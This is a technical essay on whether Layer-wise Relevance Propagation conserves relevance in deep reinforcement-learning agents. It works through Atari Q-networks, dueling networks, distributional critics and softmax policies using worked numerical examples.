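Lapuschkin and colleagues add the four maps together, which keeps the total. In the LRP-0 example, the combined map shows a relevance of 1 at that pixel and hides the opposing values that were added to get it. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) studied gradient maps of Atari agents in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They usually show only the last frame, and note that averaging signed maps over the frames would make positive and negative values cancel. If only the last frame of a conserving LRP map is shown,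 the visible relevance no longer sums to the Q-value. In the example, it would be 3 instead of 1.

### Negative Q-values

An agent that misses the ball in Pong loses a point, so negative Q-values are common. In one example from Mnih and colleagues, moving the paddle down would miss the ball, and the Q-value of that action falls to −0.9.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives the usual interpretation of signs, in which positive relevance marks inputs that push the prediction up and negative relevance marks inputs that push it down. This interpretation fails under z⁺ when the Q-value is negative, like the −9 above. For example, we can keep the hidden neurons and the input x = (1, 2) of the two-input network from the previous section but change the output to Q = 2h₁ − 5h₂. Then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so Q = 4 − 5 = −1. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole −1 to h₁, which raised the value,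 and nothing to h₂, which lowered it. Lower layers only subdivide the −1, so the relevance of every input is negative or zero.

| Rules | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ in both layers | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| LRP-0 in both layers | −8 | 9 | 1, with −2 in a bias |
| LRP-0 at the output, z⁺ below | −3.67 | 2.67 | −1 |

Setting each input to zero in turn shows which signs are right. Without x₁, Q rises from −1 to 2, so x₁ was lowering it. Without x₂, Q falls to −10, so x₂ was raising it. Yet the z⁺ map marks x₂ as the main reason Q is negative. Using LRP-0 for the output layer alone corrects the sign of x₂ and still conserves the total in this example. In a trained network, this combination would add only one conservation error, equal to the chosen action's bias, which is known.

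The z⁺ rule produces maps without negative relevance only when the Q-value is zero or more. Huber and colleagues count the absence of negative relevance, and therefore of contradictory evidence, as an advantage of the rule. When the Q-value is negative, z⁺ assigns only negative relevance, and assigns it to the evidence in the action's favour. If no hidden neuron contributes positively to the action's Q-value, the rule's denominator is zero and the map is blank, even if the Q-value is very low.

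### Q-values near zero

Suppose one hidden neuron contributes 100 to a Q-value and another contributes −99.9, so that Q = 0.1. Most rules produce a faint relevance map in this case, even though both contributions are large.

| Rule at the output | Neuron that raises Q | Neuron that lowers Q |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99.9 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 50 | −49.95 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.01 | 9.18 | −9.08 |
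| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| z⁺ | 0.1 | 0 |

All of these rules except LRP-ε preserve the total of 0.1, but the first neuron's relevance varies by a factor of a thousand. Even a γ of 0.01 reduces that relevance by more than 90%. A faint map can therefore mean that nothing on the screen matters much, or that a likely reward and a likely penalty almost cancel out.

The maps are faint because LRP uses zero as its reference value, which *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* describes as a sometimes unstated assumption. LRP distributes only the difference between the output and zero, so when Q is 0.1, there is very little relevance to distribute.

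Common display settings hide the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide each heatmap by its largest absolute value, which makes the map for a Q-value of 0.1 as bright as the map for a Q-value of 20. This is reasonable for watching where relevance moves during a game, but the scaled map has no units, and its sum can't be compared with the Q-value. Averaging the raw maps over many screens has the opposite effect, because under z⁺ the screens with Q-values near zero contribute little to the average.

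### Black pixels

LRP-0 and z⁺ multiply each weight by the pixel's value, so a black pixel, with a value of zero, always gets zero relevance. In a game, an empty space can matter as much as an object. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore switched to the w² rule in the lowest layer, and they list the flat rule as another option. Both rules give black pixels a share of the relevance, but only by ignoring pixel values.

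Take a first-layer neuron with two inputs, a white pixel with weight 0.5 and a black pixel with weight −2. Its activation is 0.5. The black pixel helps to keep the neuron active, since a brighter pixel there would switch it off. The rules divide the neuron's relevance as follows:

| First-layer rule | White pixel | Black pixel | Black pixel's share if it brightens to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
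| Flat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| w² | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| Bounded input | 20% | 80% | 76% |

Of the rules here, only the bounded-input rule assigns relevance to the black pixel for being black and reduces that relevance as the pixel brightens. It suits Atari screens because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and it preserves the total relevance over a black patch as long as the filter has at least one negative weight.

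The flat rule also creates a pattern that doesn't depend on what the game shows. The first-layer patches are 8 pixels wide and start every 4 pixels, so most pixels lie in four patches, but those in the corners lie in only one. If every first-layer neuron had the same relevance, a pixel in the middle of the screen would get four times as much as a corner pixel.

### Breakout and Video Pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Video Pinball. They started from the Q-value of the best action and used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 (the z⁺ rule) in every layer except the lowest. Their formula leaves biases out of the denominators, so the total should reach the pixels, except for relevance at neurons with no positive contributions.

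In Video Pinball, the heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. The agent steered the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. Relevance first concentrated on a pipe at the top right, where passing the ball through four times earns an extra ball. After the fourth pass, it moved to a pipe at the top left, and the agent then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly for points. The agent's play also supports this account.

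For Breakout, they measured how relevance shifted during training. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch, which gave 1,200 networks. A fully trained agent played 2,000 frames, and 500 frames from early in the game and 500 from late in the game served as test inputs for every copy. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they computed the relative relevance

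r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object).

An object that covers 36 of the 7,056 pixels and holds 5% of the relevance has r = 0.05 × 7,056/36 = 9.8, so its pixels are almost ten times as relevant as the average pixel. Dividing by the total was necessary because better-trained networks predict higher Q-values, so conservation gives their maps a higher total relevance.

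The ball became relevant first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle followed a few epochs later. After roughly 40 epochs, relevance began to rise on the tunnel, the gap a skilled player opens at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The rise levelled off at about epoch 80.

Network depth changed this sequence. An older design with two convolutional layers instead of three picked out the ball and the paddle about five epochs later, but eventually put more relevance on the tunnel. A network with three convolutional layers but only one fully connected layer picked out both objects very early, but never learned to dig tunnels and returned only three out of four balls. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers recognise objects while the fully connected layers develop strategy.

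They also varied the size of the replay memory, which stores past game situations for the network to learn from, testing 50,000, 1 million and 5 million situations. With the smallest memory, the shift towards the tunnel began earlier, was more gradual and ended at a lower level. With the largest, it came later and more abruptly, and the tunnel received more relevance. They attribute the difference to a large memory keeping unskilled early games for longer but also having room for more of the skilled later play.

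The ratio r is fairly robust to a conservation gap. It would not change if every pixel lost the same proportion of its relevance. It also can't be used to detect the sign problem, because an entirely negative map gives the same r as that map with every sign flipped. This limitation matters little in Breakout, which never deducts points, but it would matter in Pong.

The tunnel result depends heavily on the first-layer rule. The tunnel's pixels are black because its bricks have been cleared, so z⁺ would have given them no relevance at any stage of training. The w² rule gives them some, but it spreads each neuron's relevance over a patch 8 pixels wide regardless of what is there. Part of the tunnel's relevance may therefore come from neighbouring bricks or a passing ball. Gradient maps of the same networks put no weight on the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues regard this as a weakness of gradients,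 but it could also mean that the relevance belongs to nearby pixels. Since the rule stayed the same throughout training, the rise after epoch 40 reflects a change in the networks, but its exact location on the screen is less certain. The bounded-input rule would have been a useful comparison.

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) used z⁺ in every layer down to the pixels for agents that played Pong. Their maps could show relevance on balls, paddles and walls, but not on pixels with a value of zero.

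### How to measure the gap in a trained agent

No published study appears to compare the measured sum of pixel relevance with the Q-value for a trained agent. Lapuschkin et al. and Huber et al. state that the two are equal as a property of the method, and Beylier et al. assume this in their 2025 study of attention during training.

*MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to the Mamba family of sequence models, includes the kind of test that is missing. It plots the output score against the summed input relevance for each example, so perfect conservation would put every point on the diagonal. For a language model and an image classifier, the points for gradient times input fell far from the diagonal, and those for the adapted rules fell much closer. The paper attributes the remaining gap to biases in the linear and convolutional layers.

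The same test on a Q-network needs a few hundred screens from ordinary play, including some just before a lost point, where Q-values are low or negative. For each screen, the tester records the Q-value, runs LRP from it and sums the relevance over all 4 × 84 × 84 inputs before any rescaling. Recording the total at each hidden layer also helps, since a loss in one layer can cancel a gain in another. The gap between the summed relevance and Q should be in units of reward, not a percentage of Q, since a gap of 0.5 is minor when Q is 20 but is 500% of Q when Q is 0.1.

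For LRP-0, the gap between the Q-value and the total input relevance equals the sum of each bias times the derivative of Q with respect to that bias. In the example with Q = −1, the input relevance sums to 1, so the gap is −2. The only bias is −1 and its derivative is 2, which also gives −2. In a real network, if the two numbers differ by more than rounding error, the code contains a mistake or uses a different rule from the one intended.

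A second check is to train a network without biases. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) mentions this as a way to get exact conservation with rules such as LRP-0 and LRP-γ, so the gap should vanish on every screen. Removing the biases also limits what the network can learn, since an entirely black input would give every action a Q-value of zero.

If the argument about black patches is right, the total in an ordinary Atari network under z⁺ without biases should stay close to the Q-value down to the first convolutional layer, then drop in the last step to the pixels. The drop should be largest in games with a black background, and replacing z⁺ with w² in that last step should remove it.

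## What happens when value and advantage are computed separately?

A Q-network that computes value and advantage in separate streams can still conserve relevance exactly, because it adds the streams' outputs to get the Q-value. However, the rule Huber and colleagues published for dividing the score between the streams sometimes assigns it to the wrong stream and sometimes loses it altogether.

### The dueling network

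Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed this kind of network for games in which the choice of action often hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right makes little difference while the road is empty, but the agent still needs to know how good its situation is. The dueling network has the same three convolutional layers as the plain Atari network. It then splits into a value stream and an advantage stream, each with a hidden layer of 512 neurons. The value stream has one output, V, and the advantage stream has one output per action, A(a). A last step without trainable weights combines them:

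Q(a) = V + A(a) − mean(A),

where mean(A) is the average of the advantage outputs over all N actions.

Without the subtraction, raising V by 100 and lowering every A(a) by 100 would leave every Q-value unchanged, so V and A(a) would have no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues report that this simpler sum also performed poorly. They considered subtracting the largest advantage output, which would make V the Q-value of the best action. They subtracted the mean instead because it made training more stable, although it leaves V and the advantages off by a constant.

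As a result, V is the average of the Q-values, not the state value, as Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) show in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*. An action's centred advantage, A(a) − mean(A), is its Q-value minus that average. In the falling-ball game, a perfectly trained network would give Q-values of 9 for moving left and −9 for both staying and moving right. Its V would be −3 and the centred advantage of moving left would be 12, even though the state's true value is 9 because a good player is certain to catch the ball.

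### Why two separate maps do not add up

One way to explain a dueling network is to run LRP twice, once from V and once from A(a). If both runs conserve relevance, the two maps sum to V + A(a), but the Q-value is V + A(a) − mean(A). Suppose V is 10 and the advantage outputs for three actions are 7.5, 7 and 6.5. Their mean is 7, so the first action has a Q-value of 10.5, but its two maps sum to 17.5. Adding 100 to all three advantage outputs would raise that sum to 117.5 and leave every Q-value unchanged. Training does not correct such an offset, because the training error depends only on the Q-values.

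Separate maps can still be useful when nobody needs shares of the Q-value. In Wang and colleagues' gradient maps for Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the score and to the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage stream was sensitive mainly to cars directly ahead. Rosynski and colleagues used separate gradient maps to debug an agent that already scored over 3,000 points. Its value-stream gradients were strong but chaotic, which led them to two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

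### Dividing the Q-value between the streams

Huber and colleagues rejected two separate runs because the relevance would not add up to the Q-value. They start from Q(a) and divide it in proportion to the positive parts of V and the centred advantage, in the manner of the z⁺ rule. With V⁺ = max(0, V) and A⁺ = max(0, A(a) − mean(A)), the shares are

R(V) = Q(a) · V⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺)
R(A) = Q(a) · A⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺).

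All of R(A) goes to the output A(a), and the other actions' outputs get none, although they are included in the mean. Each stream then uses the z⁺ rule to pass its share down to the last convolutional layer, which receives both amounts. Huber and colleagues colour the relevance from the value stream red and the relevance from the advantage stream green. Apart from the losses already described for z⁺, the red and green relevance sum to Q(a).

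Four simple cases show how the split behaves. The last column gives an alternative that keeps the signs.

| V | Centred advantage | Q(a) | Split by positive parts: value, advantage | Signed split: value, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10, 0.5 | 10, 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5, 0 | 10, −0.5 |
| −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0, −4.5 | −5, 0.5 |
| −5 | −0.5 | −5.5 | nothing passed on | −5, −0.5 |

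When the value V and the centred advantage are both positive, each stream receives relevance equal to its contribution. If only the advantage is negative, the total relevance is still correct, but the relevance map no longer shows that the action is worse than average.

The split goes wrong when, for example, V is −5 and the centred advantage is 0.5. The action is better than average, but the advantage stream receives all of the relevance, −4.5, and z⁺ turns this into negative relevance on the pixels that favoured the action. The value stream receives none, although it caused the low forecast. A smaller advantage makes the error larger. At 0.01 the advantage stream receives −4.99, and at exactly zero neither part is positive, so all the relevance disappears.

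An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can run into this error often. The Q-value of its chosen action is never below the average, so the centred advantage is zero or more. The split then works only if V is positive, which it often isn't in Pong. A negative centred advantage comes up only when someone asks why the agent rejected an action, such as moving left.

### Is a blank map justified?

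Huber and colleagues argue that when V and the centred advantage are both negative, there is no evidence for the prediction, so propagating nothing is justified. This fits their aim of showing only evidence for the chosen action. It also does little harm in practice if people only ask about the chosen action, because that action can lose its relevance in this way only if all the Q-values are equal.

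The argument that negative forecasts contain nothing worth showing is still weak. Conservation was the reason for rejecting two separate runs, but when the Q-value is −5.5, the split loses all of it. The resulting blank map also looks the same as the map for a Q-value of zero. By the same argument, the map should be blank when V is −5 and the centred advantage is 0.5, but the split passes on −4.5.

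The reward function's arbitrary zero point also affects whether the map is blank. If every return were 10 points higher, V would be 5 instead of −5, and for an action with a centred advantage of −0.5, the split would send 4.5 points to the value stream.

### Keeping the signs

The formula for Q(a) is already a sum, so one can send each term back unchanged. V receives V, and the advantage stream receives the centred advantage. Within the advantage stream, the mean is spread over all the outputs:

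R(V) = V
R(A(a)) = (1 − 1/N) · A(a)
R(A(i)) = −A(i)/N for every other action i.

These shares sum to Q(a) whatever their signs, and no denominator can reach zero. This is LRP-0 applied to the last step of the network, but it can produce negative relevance, which Huber and colleagues wanted to avoid. Positive relevance from one stream can also cancel negative relevance from the other at the same pixel, so showing the two streams' maps side by side is better than showing only their sum.

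The shares assigned to individual advantage outputs can be misleading even when their sum is correct. With outputs of 7.5, 7 and 6.5, the shares for the first action are 5, −2.33 and −2.17, which sum to the centred advantage of 0.5. If all three outputs were 100 higher, the shares would be 71.67, −35.67 and −35.5. They would still sum to 0.5, but their sizes would mostly reflect the added 100, which has no effect on the centred advantage.

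Merging the last two steps of the network avoids these arbitrary amounts. The advantage outputs are weighted sums without a ReLU, so the centred advantage is a weighted sum as well:

A(a) − mean(A) = Σⱼ hⱼ(wⱼₐ − w̄ⱼ) + bₐ − b̄.

Here hⱼ is the activation of hidden neuron j in the advantage stream, wⱼₐ is its weight for action a, bₐ is that action's bias, and w̄ⱼ and b̄ are averages over all actions. Any offset that the actions share cancels. A dueling network is therefore equivalent to a plain Q-network with 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer, 512 from each stream, so everything derived above for plain Q-networks applies to it. Under LRP-0, the output layer's conservation gap is the value stream's output bias plus bₐ − b̄.

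LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons the same relevance whether or not one merges the steps first. With z⁺ in the last layer of the advantage stream, the large positive and negative shares may go to different neurons and not cancel, so merging the steps is safer.

Even a correct split can assign very little relevance to the advantage stream. Wang and colleagues report that in the game Seaquest, the values of a trained agent's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. If V is 15 and the centred advantage is 0.04, the value stream receives 99.7% of the relevance under either split. The combined map is then almost entirely a map of V, which is the same for every action. Whether V belongs in an explanation of the agent's choice is a separate question.

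### The argmax rule

Huber and colleagues combined their split with the argmax rule, a winner-takes-all rule for convolutional layers. They wanted maps for people without a machine-learning background, and cited research showing that people prefer explanations that pick out specific evidence to ones that list every cause. They used z⁺ in the fully connected layers and again in the last step, where the argmax rule would have left only a few scattered pixels.

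A neuron in the third convolutional layer takes in an area of 36 × 36 pixels. The argmax rule passes that neuron's relevance to one neuron in the second layer and then to one in the first, which covers only 8 × 8 pixels. All of the relevance ends up in about 5% of the area that influenced the third-layer neuron. This would also happen in an untrained network, so a sharper map is not evidence that the agent relies on fewer objects.

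The argmax rule can also give no relevance to an object that matters. Suppose an alien contributes 5 to a neuron and an obstacle contributes 4.9. Removing the obstacle would lower the neuron's sum by almost half, but the argmax rule gives all the relevance to the alien. If the alien's contribution fell to 4.8, the obstacle would receive all of it instead. The z⁺ rule divides the relevance almost equally in both cases.

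### What the three games show

Huber and colleagues trained dueling agents on Enduro, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They compared the z⁺ and argmax maps by eye and showed one screen from each game.

In Enduro, the z⁺ map of the advantage stream's relevance highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, while the argmax map highlighted only the cars in front of the player. The gradient map that Wang and colleagues published marked roughly the same area in front of the player. This agreement gives the argmax map some support, but the gradient map came from a different agent in a similar but not identical situation.

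In Space Invaders, the z⁺ map highlighted most of the aliens and all of the obstacles that the player can hide behind, whereas the argmax map highlighted only aliens on the outside of the formation, which the agent could hit. Huber and colleagues concluded that the agent ignored the obstacles and suggested that a good strategy may not need them. They did not test this by removing the obstacles. The argmax map alone does not support their conclusion, because the argmax rule can give zero relevance to an input that contributes almost as much as the largest one.

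In Ms. Pac-Man, the z⁺ map covered nearly everything in the maze, while the argmax map concentrated on the area around the player. Huber and colleagues also tried keeping only the 42 highest relevance values of the z⁺ map. In Space Invaders the result resembled the argmax map, but in Ms. Pac-Man the player's position disappeared from the map. Deleting the lower values also breaks conservation.

These comparisons establish that the argmax maps are more selective, but they do not test the split between value and advantage, because Huber and colleagues report neither the two streams' shares of the relevance nor the total. The split fails for negative Q-values, which should be rare in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man because these games never deduct points. Beylier and colleagues criticise the wider practice of interpreting a few frames from a trained agent by eye, because it encourages people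 to find a story that fits. The public code, *LRP argmax*, describes only the argmax rule, so anyone who wants the split has to program it.

A later test raises doubts about the red and green maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, replaced the trained weights of plain DQN agents with random ones, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the argmax maps over 1,000 steps of Pac-Man. The maps depended on the trained weights, but too little on those of the fully connected layers, so they did not distinguish well between actions. In a dueling network, the value and advantage streams differ only in their fully connected layers. If the maps have the same weakness there, the red and green maps may look alike even when the two streams respond to different things.

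### Does the split cover every version of DQN?

Huber and colleagues stated in 2019 that their extension makes LRP usable on all then-current versions of DQN, because no other improvement considerably changes the network. Newer designs do change how the network combines its outputs. Regularized Dueling Q-learning adds V and A(a) without subtracting the mean, and adds a penalty on large outputs to the training error. A split by positive parts then has to use A(a) itself, and the map can be blank even for the action the agent chooses. Suppose three actions have Q-values of −5, −5.5 and −6. The penalty is smallest when V is their sum divided by four, −4.125, which leaves an A(a) of −0.875 for the best action. Both parts are negative, so the split passes on no relevance, while the signed version passes −4.125 to V and −0.875 to A(a).

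Nagarajan and colleagues propose a network with no value stream at all. Its outputs z(a) pass through a fixed final layer,

Q(a) = z(a) + (k/N) · Σᵢ z(i),

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. With two actions, outputs of 3 and 1 and k = 2, the Q-values are 7 and 5. There is nothing to split between streams, but LRP-0 handles the layer like any other weighted sum, dividing the 7 into 6 from the action's own output and 1 from the other.

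These two newer designs may matter more in future than the original dueling network. Wang and colleagues found that the dueling network beat a single-stream network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games. But when Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 57 games with modern training settings, the dueling network no longer outperformed plain DQN, while both newer designs did.

The claim also has to hold for Rainbow, the algorithm that Huber and colleagues call the state of the art. Rainbow combines the dueling architecture with several other improvements, one of which replaces each action's single Q-value with a probability distribution over returns.

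## What happens when the output is a distribution or a motor command?

Relevance propagation can conserve total relevance when a critic averages quantiles or a policy network outputs a torque, because both end in a weighted sum. Rainbow and many newer critics use a softmax, which is not a weighted sum, and the standard ways of passing relevance through it either change the total or assign it to the wrong outputs.

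### Quantile critics

A distributional critic predicts the range of returns an action may bring, not only their average. QR-DQN does this with N outputs per action. Output i estimates the return at the quantile fraction (2i − 1)/(2N), in the notation of *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). With four outputs, the first fraction is 1/8, so the agent's return should fall below the first output only one time in eight.

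The Q-value is the average of the network's outputs. If they are −8, 2, 10 and 12, Q is 4. LRP-0 gives each output a quarter of its own value, so the shares are −2, 0.5, 2.5 and 3, which sum to 4. The z⁺ rule gives 0, 0.33, 1.67 and 2, which also sum to 4, but the zero for the −8 output hides the risk of a large loss.

Each QR-DQN output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the average of the N outputs is also a weighted sum, with averaged weights and bias. A QR-DQN network is therefore equivalent to a plain Q-network, and the same conditions for conservation apply. LRP can also start from a single quantile, for example to explain the forecast of −8. Under LRP-0, the average of the relevance maps for the four quantiles is the map for Q.

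TQC, which *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) describes as an extension of QR-DQN to continuous control, drops the highest quantiles to get a more pessimistic estimate. Without the 12, the average above falls to 1.33 and the LRP-0 shares become −2.67, 0.67, 3.33 and 0. LRP-0 still conserves the total, but the total is now the pessimistic estimate, so a researcher has to state whether the map explains that estimate or the full average.

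Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the quantile fraction as an extra input, turn it into a vector called the quantile embedding, and multiply that vector element by element with the features computed from the screen. Suppose a feature of 2 is multiplied by an embedding value of 1.5, and the product of 3 has a relevance of 3. Gradient times input gives 3 to each factor, which doubles the total. Holding the embedding fixed avoids this, because 1.5 then acts as an ordinary weight and the feature receives all the relevance. Holding it fixed is reasonable because the fraction is not part of the game screen. IQN averages over randomly drawn fractions, so a test of conservation must use the same draws for the Q-value and the relevance.

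### Categorical critics

A categorical critic fixes a list of return levels z₁, …, zₘ in advance and predicts how likely each one is. The network outputs one logit lᵢ per level, and Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, write the Q-value as

Q = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

C51, the distributional part of Rainbow, works this way with 51 levels.

A distribution with only two levels, 0 and 10, and logits 0 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 has probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so Q is 7.5. The derivative of Q with respect to a logit is pᵢ(zᵢ − Q), which is −1.875 for the lower level and 1.875 for the upper one. Multiplying each logit by its derivative gives 0 and 2.06. The total, 2.06, is 5.44 less than Q, even though the network in this example has no biases or stabilizer.

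In general, this total is

Σᵢ lᵢpᵢ(zᵢ − Q),

which is the covariance of logit and return level under the predicted probabilities. It measures how strongly higher logits go with higher returns, and it has no fixed relation to Q. If every return level were 10 points higher, Q would be 17.5 and the total would still be 2.06.

The same loss occurs with a published LRP rule for softmax layers. AttnLRP, an extension of LRP to transformers, derives the rule from a Taylor expansion, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the rule follows from gradient times input. The rule also gives 2.06 when applied to the two-level critic. In vision transformers, where the softmax computes attention weights, *HiLRP* (2026) found that this rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while a rule that holds the softmax outputs fixed kept 0.82.

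Holding the softmax outputs fixed doesn't help a categorical critic. The critic multiplies its probabilities by constant return levels, so if the probabilities are also held constant, no relevance reaches the screen. The method works in attention because the fixed weights multiply activations that depend on the input, and relevance can continue through those.

### Level times probability

A simple way to keep the total is to give each logit its term in the sum, zᵢpᵢ. In the two-level example the shares are 0 and 7.5, as conservation requires. With three levels, the signs go wrong:

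| Return level | Probability | Level times probability | Change in Q per unit of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 1.4 |

The Q-value is 8. The middle level, a return of 5, receives a relevance of 1, but raising its logit would lower Q by taking probability mostly from the top level. Pixels that make a return of 5 more likely would therefore appear as reasons for the high forecast. The lowest level receives no relevance, although raising its logit would lower Q the most. If all returns were 10 points lower, the relevances from the lowest level to the top would be −1, −1 and 0. The top level would then receive no relevance, although it is the only level where raising the logit increases Q.

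A second problem arises at the next step down, where LRP-0 divides each share by the logit it passes through. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the shares, even though all the probabilities stay the same. Suppose two hidden neurons contribute 2 and −0.90 to the upper logit of 1.10 in the two-level example. They receive 13.65 and −6.15 of its 7.5 points. If the biases add 1 to both logits, the Q-value and the probabilities don't change, but the neurons receive 7.15 and −3.22, and 3.57 points stay in the bias. If the biases instead subtract 1.10, the upper logit is zero and the division fails.

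Both problems disappear if one follows the whole change in Q as the logits grow from zero to their actual values. When all logits are zero, every level is equally likely, and the two-level critic predicts 5. Multiply the logits by a factor t, let t rise from 0 to 1, and add up each hidden neuron's effect on Q along the way. Its relevance is

Rⱼ = hⱼ Σᵢ wⱼᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the average of pᵢ(zᵢ − Q) over the path.

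The Gᵢ sum to zero, so anything a neuron adds equally to all logits cancels. In the example, the two neurons receive 4.55 and −2.05, whether or not the biases add the same constant to every logit. These sum to 2.5, the Q-value of 7.5 minus the starting prediction of 5. The 5 is the plain average of the return levels and does not depend on the screen, so it can be reported separately, like the bias of an output neuron. Any logit biases that differ between levels also receive some of the relevance. This correction is derived from the definitions and is not a published LRP rule for critics.

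Rainbow adds its value and advantage streams separately for each return level, then applies the softmax. The extension by Huber and colleagues uses a single state value V to split relevance between the streams. Rainbow has no such value, so the extension does not cover it without an added rule for the softmax.

### How common are categorical critics?

Categorical critics are no longer unusual. Farebrother and colleagues trained value functions with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, instead of the usual squared error. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, turns each target value into a bell-shaped set of probabilities over neighbouring levels. On Atari it outperformed both squared error and C51. With large networks, the gains over squared error included about 30% on single Atari games and 67% on simulated robotic manipulation.

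They also trained a network with a softmax and squared error, and found no gain. The benefit came mostly from the cross-entropy loss, which needs probabilities. Designers therefore can't replace the softmax with a single output to make the critic easier to explain without losing most of this benefit. The advantage depends on the task, however. When they removed the random repetition of actions from the Atari games, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well.

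By April 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described categorical value learning as widely adopted, with SimbaV2 and BRC as examples. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced SimbaV2, explains that it switched because a single Q-value trained with squared error was susceptible to outliers. FastTD3, a fast method for training simulated robots, also uses a C51 critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to language models that learn mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning. Doing so raised the average score on five sets of competition problems from 15.88 to 18.74 without changing the policy's training rule.

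*FastDSAC* (2026) argues that fixed return levels have drawbacks, because the right range varies with the task and a finite number of levels limits precision. In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) let the agent learn the lowest and highest levels during training. The plain average of the levels, which was 5 in the example above, then changes during training too, and this matters when comparing relevance maps from different stages.

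Most of these newer methods are actor-critic, with a separate policy network that chooses the actions. Someone explaining the agent's behaviour can therefore run LRP on the policy network and avoid the critic's softmax. This isn't possible in Rainbow, where the critic chooses the actions.

### Softmax policies

For a softmax policy, propagation usually starts from the logit of the chosen action, and conservation works as it does for a Q-value. But the total relevance has no fixed meaning, because the policy depends only on the differences between logits.

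In the falling-ball game, the policy moved left with probability 3/4 and stayed with probability 1/4. Logits of 1.10 and 0 produce these probabilities, but so do 101.10 and 100, or −1 and −2.10. A conserving map for moving left would sum to 1.10, 101.10 or −1, even though the agent behaves the same way in each case. The added constant can also differ from screen to screen. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that nothing in classifier training makes a network relate such shifts to the image systematically. Training a softmax policy on its action probabilities doesn't constrain the constant either.

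The difference between two logits avoids this, since a shared constant cancels. It also has a clear meaning:

l(left) − l(stay) = ln(p(left)/p(stay)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The starting score now means that moving left is three times as likely as staying. As in the dueling network, the difference is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, with weights wⱼ,left − wⱼ,stay, so LRP can start from it as it would from any other output.

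Subtracting two finished relevance maps is less safe, because a constant added to both logits can change the result. Suppose the z⁺ rule without biases splits the relevance of moving left 60/40 between two pixels and the relevance of staying equally. With logits of 1.10 for moving left and 0 for staying, the difference map is 0.66 and 0.44. If the network's biases add 100 to both logits, the difference map becomes 10.66 and −9.56. It still sums to 1.10, but the added constant now accounts for most of each pixel's value.

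With more than two actions, one can compare the chosen action with all the others at once. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, examined a method that subtracts the other classes' maps from the chosen class's map, weighting each by its class's probability among the remaining classes. If the chosen action has a probability of 0.6 and the others have 0.3 and 0.1, the others' weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The weights sum to one, so a shared constant cancels here too. For most gradient-based methods, the result is proportional to an explanation that starts from the probability after the softmax. Such an explanation need not sum to that probability. In the example, multiplying each logit by the gradient of the chosen action's probability and adding the products gives 0.23, not 0.6.

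Eriksson and colleagues repeated the original tests on image classifiers. Changing an image along the ordinary gradient map mainly raised the class's logit, while changing it along the weighted map raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. They also blurred bird photographs except for the parts that a map marked as favouring the second most likely species. With Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, the ordinary map raised that species' probability relative to the top one from 0.29 to 0.46, and the weighted map raised it to 0.76. The tests used classifiers rather than agents, but a softmax policy has the same kind of output.

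Robots can also have softmax policies. *RN-D* (2026) divides the range of each motor command into bins and gives each bin a logit. Explaining why the agent preferred one bin to another requires the difference between their logits. Explaining the average command raises the covariance problem again, with forces in place of return levels.

### Motor commands

In continuous control, the average motor command is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so LRP-0 applies to it as it does to a Q-value. The relevance map for a torque of −0.8 can sum to −0.8, apart from the biases. The sign gives the direction in which the motor turns, so negative relevance marks inputs that push the joint in the negative direction. The random variation that the agent adds to the average does not come from the input, so it should not be in the starting score.

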